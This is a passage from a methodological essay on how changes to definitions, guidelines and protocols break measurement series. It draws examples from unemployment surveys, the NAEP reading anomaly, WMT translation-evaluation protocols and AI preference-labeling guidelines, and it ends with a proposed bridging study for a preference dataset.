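One practical test is to describe a case in full and ask whether the people who wrote the two versions would want the same answer. They would for a permanently dismissed worker who says "I was laid off", so the new layoff questions measure the same concept better. They would want different answers for the person who gave up three years ago, because the concept itself changed.

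A small change of concept needn't end a series. Before 1994, people waiting to start a new job within 30 days counted as unemployed even if they weren't looking for work. Afterwards, they counted only if they had looked in the past four weeks. The group was so small that BLS could treat this as a minor revision and continue the same unemployment rate series.

### Three hard cases for labeling guidelines

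Suppose raters using the old guideline choose "the more helpful answer", and the new guideline adds that extra length doesn't make an answer more helpful. If the developer always meant this, raters who rewarded length were making a mistake and the new guideline corrects it. But if supervisors used to praise raters for choosing the more thorough answer, the developer has changed its standard. Old training examples and replies to raters' questions can show which happened. Higher agreement between raters doesn't distinguish the two cases, because raters can also agree more closely on a new standard.

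It's best to settle which definition the developer originally meant before seeing any results, because a developer that wants an unbroken trend has an incentive to decide that it meant the new one all along.

A guideline that ranks safety above helpfulness is a change of concept, but only for pairs where the two conflict. Suppose raters mark which answer is safer and which is more helpful in 100 pairs, and the developer then applies each priority to the same marks:

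| | Pairs | Winner if helpfulness comes first | Winner if safety comes first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious answer is safer and more helpful | 40 | Cautious | Cautious |
| Cautious answer is safer, other is more helpful | 30 | Other | Cautious |
| Equally safe, cautious answer is more helpful | 10 | Cautious | Cautious |
| Equally safe, other answer is more helpful | 20 | Other | Other |
| Share won by the cautious answer | | 50% | 80% |

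The share rises by 30 points although no rater has changed a judgment. This gap equals the share of pairs in conflict, which can differ between models, so it is a poor adjustment factor. If the next model adds proper warnings to its fuller answers, 20 of the conflicting pairs might become equally safe. The gap would then be 10 points, and an adjustment of 30 would be 20 points too large.

In the third case, the developer tells raters to ignore their own moral views. A rater who disapproves of gambling might reject an answer that explains betting odds, then choose it once told to apply only the written rules. If the series was always meant to measure how well answers follow company policy, the first label was an error and the new instruction makes the measurement more accurate. But if the series was meant to measure what people prefer, the first label was correct, and the new instruction changes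 what is being measured because the second label doesn't reflect the rater's preferences.

### Coding the same thing both ways

When the concept has changed, an overlap can still show how the old and new categories relate. When European statistical offices updated their industry classification to fit a changed economy, a firm could belong in one industry under the old system and a differently defined one under the new. Both codes could be correct, so a difference between them did not mean that either was biased.

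Statistical offices that give each firm both its old and new industry codes can work out how much of each old industry went into each new one. Van den Brakel and colleagues recommend recoding all the firms on the list they sample from, not just the sampled ones, because this makes the estimates under both systems more precise.

For preference labels, the equivalent is to record safety and helpfulness separately, as in the table above. The developer can then apply either priority to any month's data without a backcast. This works only if raters make the separate judgments the same way under either priority.

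### The 1986 reading anomaly

According to a well-known maxim, anyone who wants to measure change shouldn't change the measure. It comes from a puzzle in the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), which tests samples of American students. Between 1984 and 1986, reading scores appeared to drop steeply among 9- and 17-year-olds, while 13-year-olds improved slightly.

*Drop in Scores On Reading Test Baffles Experts* (Rothman, 1988) reported that other reading tests showed no such drop. Officials even considered whether the explosion of the space shuttle Challenger, which happened on a testing day, had upset the students. *The NAEP 1985-86 Reading Anomaly* (Beaton, Ferris and colleagues, 1988) ruled out errors in sampling, scaling and quality control. It couldn't rule out changes in the assessment process or estimate their effect from the existing data.

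A government panel also blamed the test. Rothman (1988), in *NAEP's 'Anomaly' Blamed on Changes In Test's Design*, reports that students had taken it 22 days earlier in 1986 than in 1984 and had answered more background questions. The panel thought the 1984 scores might also have been unusually high, because stiffer graduation requirements had pushed more weak students to drop out. One of its 15 members, the reading researcher Jeanne Chall, argued instead that the decline was real and that schools' shift away from phonics had hurt weaker readers.

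In 1988 NAEP gave samples of students the 1984 and 1986 versions of its reading assessment. Zwick, Beaton and colleagues analyzed the results in *The Effect of Changes in the National Assessment* (1990). They found that reading performance had declined slightly at all three ages between 1984 and 1986 and had returned to its 1984 level by 1988, as Rothman reports in *‘Anomaly’ in 1986 Reading Results Is Reconfirmed* (1990). The large drops in the original 1986 results probably arose because students saw the 1984 questions in a different context that year.

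A small dip that disappears within two years doesn't fit Chall's explanation well, since schools are unlikely to have dropped phonics and brought it back that fast. But the report described the results as "not fully understood" and advised, "When measuring change, do not change the measure." NAEP kept the 1986 scores out of its published trend.

The anomaly is strong evidence that a measure can change even when its questions stay the same. A developer that keeps its comparison question but places it after several others in a longer task may have changed the measure too.

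Hackett and Conrad (2026), in *Changing survey measures and measuring change*, still repeat the maxim almost word for word, but they accept that there are often good reasons to change a question. In 2016 Australia's census moved "no religion" from last to first in the list of answers, and the share choosing it rose from 24% to 33%. Over the same period, surveys that had kept their question recorded a rise of about 3 points. Hackett and Conrad want organizations to test such changes by randomly assigning people to the old or new question, and to publish the difference.

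### When the question stays the same and its meaning doesn't

Keeping the measure fixed can also mislead. According to Polivka and Miller, most people once understood "layoff" as a temporary spell without work, but by the late 1980s and early 1990s, the majority used it for permanent job losses. People were therefore answering a different question even though the survey had barely changed its wording.

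Suppose that in both 1970 and 1990, 3% of workers are waiting for a recall and another 3% have lost their jobs for good. In 1970, a fifth of the people who lost their jobs for good call this a layoff, and in 1990 three-fifths do. The recorded share of workers on layoff rises from 3.6% to 4.8%, although the labor market has not changed. The bias no longer cancels out between years because it has grown from 0.6 to 1.8 percentage points.

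A parallel run in 1990 would measure a break of −1.8 points between the old question and an accurate one. Backcasting with that figure would turn 1970's 3.6% into 1.8%, though the true value was 3%. The series would then rise from 1.8% to 3%, the same false increase of 1.2 points as in the original figures.

Test questions can drift in the same way. Kolen's *Issues in Phasing Out Trend NAEP* cites an example from the psychometrician Rebecca Zwick, who helped investigate the reading anomaly. NAEP used the same science question about acid rain from 1978 to 1988. It became easier, presumably because acid rain was in the news and not because students knew more science.

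So the maxim works best over short periods, when words and circumstances have little time to change. Ho (2022) argues in *Measuring Change in a Changing World* that NAEP should aim for comparability within any window of four to eight years, rather than insist on strict comparability with the first year of the series. This is sensible advice for a school test, but the window is probably much shorter for chatbot labels, because raters' idea of a helpful answer may change as soon as they get used to a better model.

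### Does adjustment erase changes in values?

Adjusting for a new guideline might seem to remove the very thing a developer wants to see. The objection goes like this:

1. Developers revise guidelines because standards have changed.
2. Adjusting a series removes the effect of the revision.
3. So adjusting a series removes a genuine change in values.

The first premise is true of some revisions. Others fix ambiguous wording or cover things chatbots couldn't do before. Even when a developer rewrites its guidance on important moral questions, it may do so for reasons other than a change in anyone's values.

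For example, in January 2026 Anthropic replaced a list of standalone principles for its Claude models with a constitution that describes how they should behave and why. When aims conflict, Claude should generally put safety first, meaning that it should not undermine appropriate human oversight. Anthropic says this is because current models may be mistaken or have flawed values. That reason concerns models, so it would hold even if people's values had stayed the same. Anthropic uses the constitution in training, and its announcement, *Claude's new constitution*, explains that Claude itself uses it to produce training data, including rankings of possible answers.

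OpenAI's *Model Spec* is a similar document. When OpenAI published the first version in May 2024, it planned to give it to researchers and data labelers as guidelines for producing human feedback data, but hadn't yet used it in that form. In August 2025 the company reported that it had compared the document with the views of about 1,000 people and adopted some changes. That is closer to the first premise, but it shows only that the document and the public disagreed at one moment, and people may have held the same views for years. Neither statement shows when a particular revision reached raters or how much it changed their labels.

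The second premise is true by construction, but an adjustment leaves in place any change under the old guideline. The conclusion therefore also needs the premise that the change in values affects the labels only through the new guideline.

Sometimes a new guideline does change what is being measured. Suppose a company decides that its chatbot should be more careful about drug doses, and the raters' job is just to apply company policy. The cautious share is 54% in both March and April under the old guideline, but 61% in April under the new one. A series adjusted for the guideline change would be flat. The objection holds here because anyone who used that series to see whether the company's standards had changed would get the wrong answer. The series would still be useful for checking whether the raters or the models had changed.

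The objection fails when the target is the raters' own judgments and the old guideline lets raters express them. In the original March and April example, the share rose from 54% to 56% under the old guideline because raters had come to care more about caution. The developer's adjustment keeps that 2-point rise and removes the 5 points that came from giving similar people different instructions in the same month.

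In an intermediate case, raters' values have changed but the old guideline stops them from showing it. For example, a rater who has become worried about slower harms has little chance to act on that worry if the guideline requires preferring the fuller answer unless the danger is immediate. Part of the gap in April is then a real change in values that shows up only under the new guideline.

School tests provide an example of a gap that grew this way. *NAEP Framework and Trend Considerations* (Shepard, 2022) describes the effect of states beginning to concentrate on fewer mathematics topics. Numbers made up 40% of NAEP's fourth-grade mathematics score but 54% to 73% of three state tests. A 2019 study by Enis Dogan recalculated nine urban districts' NAEP scores using the state tests' weights. The median gain from reweighting was 0.5 points in 2013 and 2.3 points in 2019.

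If NAEP had switched to the new weights in 2019 and added 2.3 points to every earlier score, it would have hidden roughly 1.8 points of progress since 2013 in the topics that schools had chosen to emphasize. NAEP could not have detected this problem from a single overlap.

Running both guidelines before and after the suspected change would reveal the problem. Ho calls this a "gold" bridge study, and NAEP used one when it moved from paper to digital tests. A developer might find:

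| | March | April | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old guideline | 54% | 56% | +2 points |
| New guideline | 55% | 61% | +6 points |

With only the April overlap, the developer would backcast March to 59% and report a rise of 2 points. The extra March group shows that the rise under the new guideline was 6 points, so the adjustment would have missed 4 of them. Such a study needs many labels. Even with 2,000 in each of the four groups, the 4-point difference between the two changes has a standard error of about 2.2 points and isn't quite significant. The developer also has to finish the new guideline before the change it wants to observe takes place.

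### Publishing two series

A developer can avoid choosing between the concepts by publishing a series for each. NAEP has done this since the 1980s, with one assessment that keeps the old content and another that follows changes in teaching. From 1990, the newer assessment put more weight on reasoning. Shepard cites a comparison of eighth-grade mathematics in which 70% of the questions on the old assessment required only simple recall, compared with 42% on the new one.

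Mathematics scores rose more on the new assessment than on the old one, especially in fourth grade, and Shepard argues that nobody could have detected these extra gains if NAEP had kept only the old series or blended the two. This is the best evidence for the objection to adjustment, but it doesn't prove that new teaching methods caused the gains, since the assessments also differed in who took them and how. In reading, the new assessment was more demanding too, but the trends didn't differ significantly. So changing the concept doesn't always change the trend, and the only way to find out whether it does is to run both series for a period.

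Maintaining the old series is expensive because it needs its own data, and its content goes out of date. Haertel (2016) notes in *Future of NAEP Long-Term Trend Assessments* that the 1970 mathematics objectives included using a slide rule. NAEP dropped its old science series after 1999 because the content was seriously out of date. By 2016 it had twice postponed the next reading and mathematics tests in the old series, mainly for lack of money.

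Even the series that was supposed to stay the same needed its own bridge study when NAEP updated its procedures in 2004. NCES's *NAEP 2004 Trends in Academic Progress* reports that about 14,000 students took the old version in each subject, while 24,000 took the modified reading test and 22,000 took the modified mathematics test. According to Haertel, the results differed by only a few points.

Keeping two series is a good reply to the objection when the developer's standard has changed, because readers can see the new standard without losing the old trend. It is less useful when the new guideline merely corrects a misunderstanding, since the developer would be paying raters to repeat a known mistake, and a limited overlap is enough. As a compromise when a bridge fails, Ho suggests combining the two trends into an index with published weights, much as a consumer price index covers a changing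 basket of goods. But the weights would determine how much each standard counts, so a developer could change the trend by choosing different weights.

The developer of a reward model can't avoid the choice this way, because the model should favor the answers that are better by the current standard. If that standard now puts safety first, the developer has to find the old pairs in which safety and helpfulness conflict and have raters judge them again. In the example with 100 pairs, only 30 need new judgments. But if the old labels record only the winner, someone has to check all 100 to find those 30.

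## Changed protocols in machine translation evaluation and preference datasets

Machine translation researchers have published human judgments of AI output every year since 2006, and they have changed how they collect those judgments several times. For some of these changes, they ran the old and new methods in parallel, mostly to see whether both ranked systems in the same order. Matching rankings aren't enough to join the scores into one series.

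The judgments come from a yearly contest at the Conference on Machine Translation (WMT). Research groups submit translations of the same texts, the organizers add translations from commercial systems, and people judge them all. According to a WMT overview (2016), people ranked translations of whole sentences in ten of the contest's first eleven years.

### Ranking and direct scoring in 2016

For the ranking, a judge saw a sentence, a human reference translation and up to five systems' translations, and ranked the systems' translations from best to worst, with ties allowed. WMT split each ranking into pairs, much as the InstructGPT project did, and used a statistical model to turn the pairs into a score for each system. These scores are purely relative, so they would stay the same if every system improved equally.

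In 2016 WMT kept ranking as its official method and tried direct assessment beside it. A judge saw one translation at a time and rated, from 0 to 100, how well it expressed the meaning of the reference. Bojar, Chatterjee and colleagues (2016), in *Findings of the 2016 Conference on Machine Translation (WMT16)*, describe both:

| | Ranking | Direct assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Judges | 150 accounts from 33 research groups | 1,307 crowd workers, of whom 735 passed a quality check |
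| On the screen | Original, reference and up to five translations | Reference and one translation |
| Language directions | 12 | 7 |
| Judgments used | 569,287 pairwise comparisons | 168,000 scores |
| Sentence length | Up to 30 words | No limit |

In the seven language directions evaluated with both methods, the linear correlation between the systems' scores ranged from 0.92 to 0.997. The same system came first under both methods in five of the seven directions. In the other two, the two leaders were statistically tied in the official ranking.

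A correlation across a few systems can depend heavily on one of them. In Russian to English, the correlation was 0.96 even though a rule-based system called PROMT went from ninth of ten in the ranking to fifth in direct assessment. One very weak system scored far below the rest under both methods, which accounts for much of the agreement. Without that system, the correlation between the published scores is only about 0.78.

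PROMT's rise could have come from the new screen, the longer sentences or the switch from researchers to crowd workers. All three changed together, so the comparison doesn't show what would have happened if researchers had done the direct scoring.

Graham (2016), in *Direct Assessment*, gave the high correlation and the lighter workload as reasons to consider using direct assessment alone the next year. Ranking took about 8 hours of work per system and direct assessment perhaps 2.5, which Graham conservatively described as half the work. Direct assessment then replaced ranking.

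WMT also made a smaller change in 2016 without a parallel run. To save space, the organizers removed the instructions from the top of the ranking screen and gave them to judges separately. Agreement between judges fell in six of the eight language directions that both years included, and the average dropped from 0.42 to 0.37, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Bojar and colleagues point out that the Czech contests had more judges and many systems of nearly equal quality, which would also lower agreement. That probably explains part of the drop, but because no group kept using the old screen, nobody can tell how much moving the instructions contributed.

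### Why a matching order doesn't make a series

A correlation ignores the level of the scores and the size of the gaps between them. Suppose a new protocol relates to the old one like this:

new score = a + b × old score

The correlation is exactly 1 for any a and any positive b. The new protocol could add 20 points to every system's score or halve the gaps between scores without changing the order of the systems. An organizer can therefore name this year's winner without knowing a and b, but needs both to tell whether that winner is better than last year's.

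WMT's standardized scores make this harder still. To remove differences in generosity between judges, the organizers rescaled each judge's scores:

standardized score = (score − judge's average) / judge's standard deviation

Standardizing each judge's scores also removes any improvement that all the systems share. If next year's translations are all 10 points better, each judge's average rises by 10 and the standardized scores don't change. WMT published the raw averages as well, but these depend on how hard the texts are, and WMT chooses new texts every year.

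WMT could link two years by having one of last year's systems translate the new texts and including its translations in the new contest. Because the system stayed the same, any change in its score would reflect the texts, judges and protocol. If some judges also scored the new translations under the old protocol, WMT could separate the protocol's effect from the rest.

### Error span annotation

Under error span annotation (ESA), a judge marks the faulty parts of a translation as minor or major errors, then scores the translation from 0 to 100. Researchers developed ESA as a compromise between two earlier protocols. In MQM, trained experts sort every error into categories, which is expensive. DA+SQM, a later form of direct scoring, is cheaper but noisier.

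*Error Span Annotation* (2024) reports that judges using ESA agreed more with one another and with their own earlier judgments than judges using MQM did. They were also 32% faster and needed no training in the error categories. The test used English to German translations from WMT's 2023 contest, and *Pterodactyl* (2026) describes the new annotations as a supplement to the 2023 data. Although the translations stayed the same, the gains in agreement and speed don't show how to convert an MQM score into an ESA score.

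WMT adopted ESA for its main evaluation in 2024, and in 2025 used it for all but two of the language pairs that people judged. Keeping the same protocol doesn't guarantee the same results. *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation* (2026) compares three sets of judgments of the same eight systems. WMT's ESA judgments separated the systems into only two groups, with seven tied in one group. The researchers distinguished six groups when they ran ESA themselves, and seven when they used their own new protocol. The rankings also differed between protocols.

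Both teams nominally used the same method, yet one found two groups and the other found six. Different judges, training, screens or amounts of data could have contributed. A developer that moves its labeling to a new vendor should therefore expect a possible break, even if the written guideline stays the same, and run the two vendors side by side.

### Several translations on the screen again

The latest change partly reverses the move away from ranking. In contrastive ESA, judges see several translations at once but still score each one from 0 to 100. WMT (2026) announced that it would use this version for its 2026 judgments. *In the Blind* (2026) counts 102,060 annotated items and 561,481 marked errors across 48 systems in the 2026 release.

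Zouhar, Grundkiewicz and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive ESA*, tested the new version on English to Japanese translations from the 2025 contest. Professional translators judged nine AI systems and a human translator on 97 passages, with one, two, three or four translations on the screen. Each judge worked under all four conditions in random order but saw any given document under only one of them. Here are some of the average scores:

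| | One on screen | Two on screen | Three on screen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 80.4 | 85.4 | 83.2 |
| Command A | 76.5 | 82.2 | 78.1 |
| Claude 4 | 76.1 | 81.2 | 78.9 |
| Human translator | 75.5 | 81.2 | 81.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 72.5 | 80.7 | 77.1 |
| Laniqo | 58.0 | 68.7 | 64.5 |
| Average of all ten | 72.9 | 79.7 | 76.9 |

Showing two translations on the screen instead of one raised the average score by 6.8 points, although the translations were the same. The two sets of scores have a correlation of 0.99 across all ten, so the two screens would count as interchangeable by the 2016 standard.

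Claude 4 scored higher than DeepSeek-V3 under both conditions, by 3.6 points with one translation on the screen and by 0.5 with two. But if WMT had judged Claude 4 one year with one translation on the screen and DeepSeek-V3 the next year with two, DeepSeek-V3 would have appeared 4.6 points better.

The break also varies by system. Gemini gained 5.0 points and Laniqo, the weakest system, gained 10.7, so adding 6.8 to every old score would still leave Laniqo almost 4 points too low. A straight line does much better:

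score with two on screen ≈ 25 + 0.75 × score with one on screen

This line fits all ten averages to within about 1.3 points. It can link the two screens for these translations and judges, but other languages may need a different line. It also doesn't extend to screens with more translations, because going from two to three lowered the average again, by 2.8 points.

Some rankings also changed. The human translator ranked fifth when the screen showed one translation and third when it showed three, going from 1.0 point behind Command A to 3.2 points ahead. With 97 passages, this may be chance. If it isn't, a conclusion about whether AI has overtaken human translators could depend on how many translations are shown at once.

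Zouhar and colleagues found that judges marked fewer errors when they saw several translations at once, 1.5 per passage with three on the screen compared with 1.9 with one. The researchers had expected the opposite, since an error in one translation draws attention to the same error in another. The judges may have become more lenient once they saw that the alternatives had similar flaws, or they may have skipped minor errors because there was more to read.

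The new protocol also has clearer guidelines, a tutorial and a scale in steps of 5 points with a description of each range. Zouhar and colleagues tested these separately, on four systems with one translation on the screen. The new materials raised the number of marked errors per passage from 2.8 to 3.5, an increase of 25%. Moving from one translation to three reduced it by 21% in the larger test. If both effects occurred in the same project, the error count would barely change despite two sizable effects. This is only a rough guess, because the two tests had different judges and systems, but it shows why it was useful to test the changes separately.

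Judging several translations together also means that a system's ranking could again depend on which competitors appear beside it. Bojar and colleagues favored judging one translation at a time partly to avoid this. Zouhar and colleagues found that a stronger system on the same screen still had a small but consistent effect on scores. If the competing systems improve every year, scores could drift even under an unchanged protocol. A developer's preference series could drift in the same way when its raters see better alternatives.

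### How often researchers publish their guidelines

WMT's changes are unusually easy to study because the organizers describe their protocols and release their data. Guidelines for other labeling projects are often unavailable. In *Who Annotates in NLP?*, Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) examined 1,603 papers from leading language-processing conferences and journals between 2018 and 2025. Usable guidelines were available for 34.1% of the 2,667 labeling tasks described in these papers. The share rose from 20.1% in 2018–2021 to 39.8% in 2022–2025.

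The 34.1% figure is uncertain. An AI model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, read and coded the papers. On a test set that people had also coded, its answer about guidelines matched the agreed human answer only 72% of the time. Two people coding independently agreed just 66% of the time, so the question is hard for people too. If the model was wrong about 28% of all the tasks, the true share could be anywhere between 6% (if every error was a false "yes") and 62% (if every error was a missed guideline).

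The instructions also differed. Human coders were told to accept a link to guidelines only if it worked, while the model was told to accept links that might be broken. This would tend to raise the model's figure.

The rise over time is more believable than the level. One model coded both periods with the same prompt, so any constant bias would cancel out of the trend, and the increase of almost 20 points is far too large to be chance. The rise would be misleading only if the model's errors had changed between the periods, for example because later papers mention guidelines more prominently without giving more of their content.

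In 2022 the Association for Computational Linguistics, which runs these conferences, introduced a checklist that asks authors about their data and annotation. Kunilovskaya and colleagues tested for its effect on overall reporting with a model much like those survey agencies use to estimate breaks. They found a modest step up in 2022 followed by slower improvement than before, and no evidence of a large immediate effect. The checklist's own contribution is hard to isolate because there are only four years of data on each side and similar checklists appeared elsewhere at about the same time.

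### Published guidelines without versions

A published guideline may still omit what users need to know about a break. None of the 26 categories in the survey covers guideline versions or dates. A project that revised its guideline twice and published only the last version could count as having released its guidelines, even if most of its labels were collected under the earlier versions.

This matters whenever someone compares two releases of a preference dataset. Suppose raters choose the cautious answer 56% of the time under an old guideline and 61% under a new one, and neither figure changes. The first release has 60% of its labels from the old guideline, and the second has 20%:

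first release = 0.6 × 56 + 0.4 × 61 = 58%

second release = 0.2 × 56 + 0.8 × 61 = 60%

The preference for caution appears to rise by 2 points because the mixture of guidelines changed. If each label came with its guideline version, a user could compare labels made under the same guidelines. With only the dates of the labels and the revision, the user could at least try a time-series model. Without versions or dates, the user cannot find where the guidelines changed.

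Guideline revisions partway through a project are normal and often sensible. *Analyzing Dataset Annotation Quality Management in the Wild* (Klie, Eckart de Castilho and Gurevych, 2023) recommends labeling in batches, checking each batch, and correcting the guideline before the next. It also lists guideline changes among the causes of drift in a dataset, but working in batches means that each change happens at a known moment. A project can also send earlier batches back for correction under the final guideline, which removes the break instead of measuring it.

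But outsiders benefit only if the project reports what it did. Klie and colleagues reviewed 591 papers that introduced text datasets, 314 of which reported human labeling or checking. The papers rarely mentioned pilot studies or labeling in rounds, and often didn't describe how the work was planned and carried out. Some of these projects may well have revised their guidelines without saying so.

Both surveys are only indirect evidence about preference data. About 13% of the tasks in the 2026 survey involved comparing or ranking, and the survey covers published research, not the labels that developers buy from vendors and keep private. The InstructGPT paper is fairly open by comparison. It discloses that the instructions changed, but doesn't give the size of any break.

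Kunilovskaya and colleagues want researchers who use AI raters to report the exact model, its version and its prompts. For human raters, they ask for access to the guidelines but don't mention versions. The case for recording guideline versions is just as strong, and doing so takes very little effort. For example, *Guidelines for the Annotation and Visualization of Legal Argumentation Structures* (Chen, Liao and colleagues, 2026), a guide to labeling Chinese court decisions, has "Working Draft v1.1 (June 2026)" printed under its title.

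## A bridging plan for a preference dataset

Suppose a developer wants to change two things in the same quarter. Its new guideline has a longer passage on medical and legal risk, and its new screen shows two answers side by side instead of one above the other. It has 80 raters at one vendor, each of whom can give the study 50 labels a week. This calendar is a proposal built from survey practice. Researchers have tried only some of its steps on preference data, as the last column shows:

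| Weeks | Step | Labels | Tried on preference data? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–6 | Choose the trends to keep, pilot the screen and guideline with ten other raters, and freeze both | 1,000 | Yes, as routine calibration |
| 3–6 | Compare the screens under the old guideline | 16,000 | Partly, in small studies |
| 7 | Train half the raters on the new guideline and give the rest a refresher | – | No |
| 8–11 | Run both guidelines on the new screen | 16,000 | Partly, with changes to a single question |
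| 12 | Judge year-old answers under both guidelines | 4,000 | Partly, with no change of guideline |
| 12–13 | Train a reward model on each arm and compare them | – | Partly, with labels from an AI |
| 13 | Switch almost everyone to the new guideline and publish the results | – | No |
| Next two quarters | Keep ten raters on the old guideline | 13,000 | No |

The screen has to be ready by the end of week 2, while the guideline has until week 6.

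### Choosing the trends and freezing the guideline

The developer first decides which trends people will still need next year. Van den Brakel and colleagues advise keeping the list short, because testing many trends raises the chance of a false alarm. The usual correction makes each test stricter, so to keep the same power, the study needs about 33% more labels with three trends and about 70% more with ten. In this example, the developer names the overall share preferring the cautious answer as its main trend. It reports the tie rate and the results by topic with their margins of error, but doesn't base any decision on their statistical significance.

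The pilot should show whether raters understand the new guideline. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) required its 16 raters to match at least 80% of a set of "gold" labels and pass a debrief before they could start. A developer that borrows this test needs separate gold labels for each guideline, because the raters who had learned the new guideline best might fail if they were tested against the old guideline's labels. The developer should also use the test to give feedback rather than to exclude people, because a harder test in one arm would leave the two arms with different kinds of raters.

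The developer has to book both arms early. Lambert explains that vendors schedule raters in high-demand areas such as mathematics and coding weeks in advance, and that a typical contract delivers data over six weeks. Buyers tend to throw out more of the early batches because of quality problems. In this plan, some of the discarded data comes from week 7, when the labels are only for practice and don't count.

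### Changing the screen first

If both changes had to start on the same day, the developer could use a factorial design with most of the labels in the all-old and all-new groups. Staggering them is simpler, and it still measures the whole break:

total break = (old guideline, new screen − old guideline, old screen) + (new guideline, new screen − old guideline, new screen)

The middle combination cancels out, so the sum is right even if the new passage has a bigger effect on the new screen than it would have on the old one.

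In weeks 3 and 4, half the raters use the old screen and half use the new one, and then they swap for the next two weeks. Averaging the difference between the screens across the two groups cancels out any change in raters' preference for caution between the two periods.

With 8,000 labels per screen and every rater using both screens, the standard error is about 0.8 points, so the developer can reliably detect a break of 2.2 points or more.

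Most published tests of labeling screens are much smaller. *Intuitionistic Fuzzy Sets for Large Language Model Data Annotation* (2025) compared three ways of recording preferences, with five raters using each, and found that its own method produced the highest agreement. If differences between raters account for 2% of the variance in labels, a comparison of two groups of five raters can reliably detect only a break of about 12 points or more, even with unlimited labels.

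### Running both guidelines

In week 7 the developer groups raters by experience and expertise, then randomly assigns 40 raters to each guideline. Both arms judge the same 8,000 pairs of answers, with one rater per arm for each pair. The answers appear in the same order in both arms. The arms need separate chat channels, because a rater who asks a colleague about a hard case could otherwise get advice based on the wrong guideline.

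Each rater keeps the same guideline throughout, because raters who returned to the old one might still apply the new passage. The supervisors who answer raters' questions should swap arms, because having separate supervisors may have distorted the Current Population Survey's parallel run. Averaging the gap between the arms before the swap with the gap after it cancels out any difference between supervisors.

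In weeks 3 to 6, all 80 raters were using the old guideline, so any gap between the labels from the two future arms came from who was in them or from chance. The developer subtracts that gap from the gap in weeks 8 to 11. If 2% of the variance lies between raters, this reduces the standard error of the guideline's break from about 1.75 points to 1.10. The developer can replace the 2% with a figure from its own past labels if it recorded who made each one.

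The results might look like this:

| | Estimated break | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| New screen | +1 point | 0.78 |
| New guideline | +4 points | 1.10 |
| Both | +5 points | 1.35 |

The 95% confidence interval for the total runs from 2.4 to 7.6 points. This is a little too narrow because the new passage won't affect all raters equally. If its effect varies across raters with a standard deviation of 5 points, the standard error of the guideline effect rises to about 1.4 points.

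After the switch, ten randomly chosen raters from the old arm stay on the old guideline for two more quarters, judging some of the same pairs as their colleagues. Statistics Netherlands similarly kept its old crime survey running for four years. With 6,500 old-guideline labels a quarter, the developer could detect a change of about 4 points in the break. That would be enough to show whether the guideline's effect had roughly doubled or disappeared, but not to catch a slow drift. If several of the ten leave, their replacements will have no labels from before the change, and the comparison will become less precise.

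### Judging stored answers again

Unlike a survey agency, a developer can show today's raters exactly what last year's raters saw. In week 12, both arms judge the same 2,000 pairs, chosen at random from those that raters labeled a year ago. Suppose these are the shares preferring the cautious answer:

| | Last year's raters, old screen | Today's raters, new screen |
|---|---|---|
| Old guideline | 50% (stored labels) | 53% |
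| New guideline | Unknown | 58% |

The guideline change causes a break of 5 points on the old answers, close to the 4 points on current ones. Changes in the prompts or models therefore don't seem to have badly distorted the backcast, although the difference between the two breaks has a standard error of about 2 points. Under the old guideline, the share rose from 50% to 53%. The new screen accounts for about 1 of those 3 points. The other 2 come from chance, different raters or changed views, which we can't separate using the stored answers.

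A backcast needs the unknown cell. The best estimate for it is 50 + 1 + 5 = 56%, not 58%, which also includes whatever else changed over the year. This estimate assumes that last year's raters would have reacted to the new screen and guideline as today's raters do. If the new passage would have moved them by only 1 point, the right figure is 52%. Relabeling can't test this assumption, because even returning raters have since read a year's worth of chatbot answers.

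People also change their choices when nothing else changes. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people judged answers to their own ChatGPT questions and repeated 75 of the comparisons three days later, without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer 68% of the time. The rate was 73.9% for answers they had first called much better and 58.6% for those they had called slightly better. With so few comparisons, that gap could be due to chance, and professional raters may be more consistent. But a developer should still expect many labels to change for reasons unrelated to the new guidelines or collection mode.

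The old-guideline arm shows how many labels flip even when the guideline stays the same. If 36% of the stored labels flip under the new guideline and 32% flip under the old one, the guideline change accounts for only about 4 percentage points. A developer that relabeled only under the new guideline might conclude that a third of its archive was wrong.

Relabeling only the pairs in which last year's raters rejected the cautious answer would be even more misleading. Some of those labels were close calls that went against caution by chance, so the cautious share would rise with relabeling even under the old guideline. A random sample avoids this. If the developer wants to correct a particular kind of label, it should have some raters judge the same pairs under the old guideline for comparison.

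Stored pairs with an objectively better answer can also serve as a check on the study itself. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) split its gold pairs into objective and subjective ones before measuring how well different labeling methods matched the original human labels. If one answer gets a sum right and the other doesn't, a new guideline passage on medical risk shouldn't change the winner. A large break on such pairs would suggest that the arms differ in something else, such as how carefully their raters read.

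### Bridging AI raters separately

A developer can rerun an old AI rater as often as it likes, because a new guideline affects the rater only if someone puts it in the prompt. Rerunning it requires the exact model version, the prompt, the settings, the order of the answers and the code that turned the model's output into a label. If the developer used another company's model and that company has withdrawn it, the old rater can no longer be rerun.

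If the old AI rater and the stored pairs are still available, the developer first reruns the rater on those pairs. It should reproduce its old labels apart from small differences between runs. If it doesn't, there has been an unrecorded change, perhaps an update by the model's provider. The developer then runs the new AI rater on the same pairs. The developer can also use the new rater to relabel the whole archive, which replaces the backcast with real labels, so the developer no longer has to assume that the break was always the same size.

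Running both AI raters on 8,000 pairs, with the answers in both orders, takes 32,000 judgments and costs less than $320. According to Lambert, AI feedback now costs less than a cent per label, while a human label costs between $1 and more than $10. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023) estimated $0.06 for a preference label from an AI and $0.67 for one from a person.

Bridging is worth doing because a change in an AI rater's method can affect the final chatbot. *AIR* (2025) compared several ways for an AI to label preference data. A basic prompt that scored one answer at a time led to better results than pairwise scoring on all five benchmarks, and the finding held with a different AI rater.

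But the result bridges only the AI labels. Lambert describes human preference data as noisy with little bias and AI preference data as biased with little noise, so a very precise estimate of the break in the AI labels may reflect the AI's own biases. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, AI evaluators chose answers that drew on the user's personal history substantially more often than the users themselves did. The developer should keep separate series for human and AI raters. If it publishes only a combined figure, replacing some human labels with AI ones will create another break.

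### Comparing the reward models

The average label can stay the same while the labels teach a reward model something quite different. Suppose half the prompts are medical and half are everyday questions, and the new guideline makes raters more cautious about the former and less cautious about the latter:

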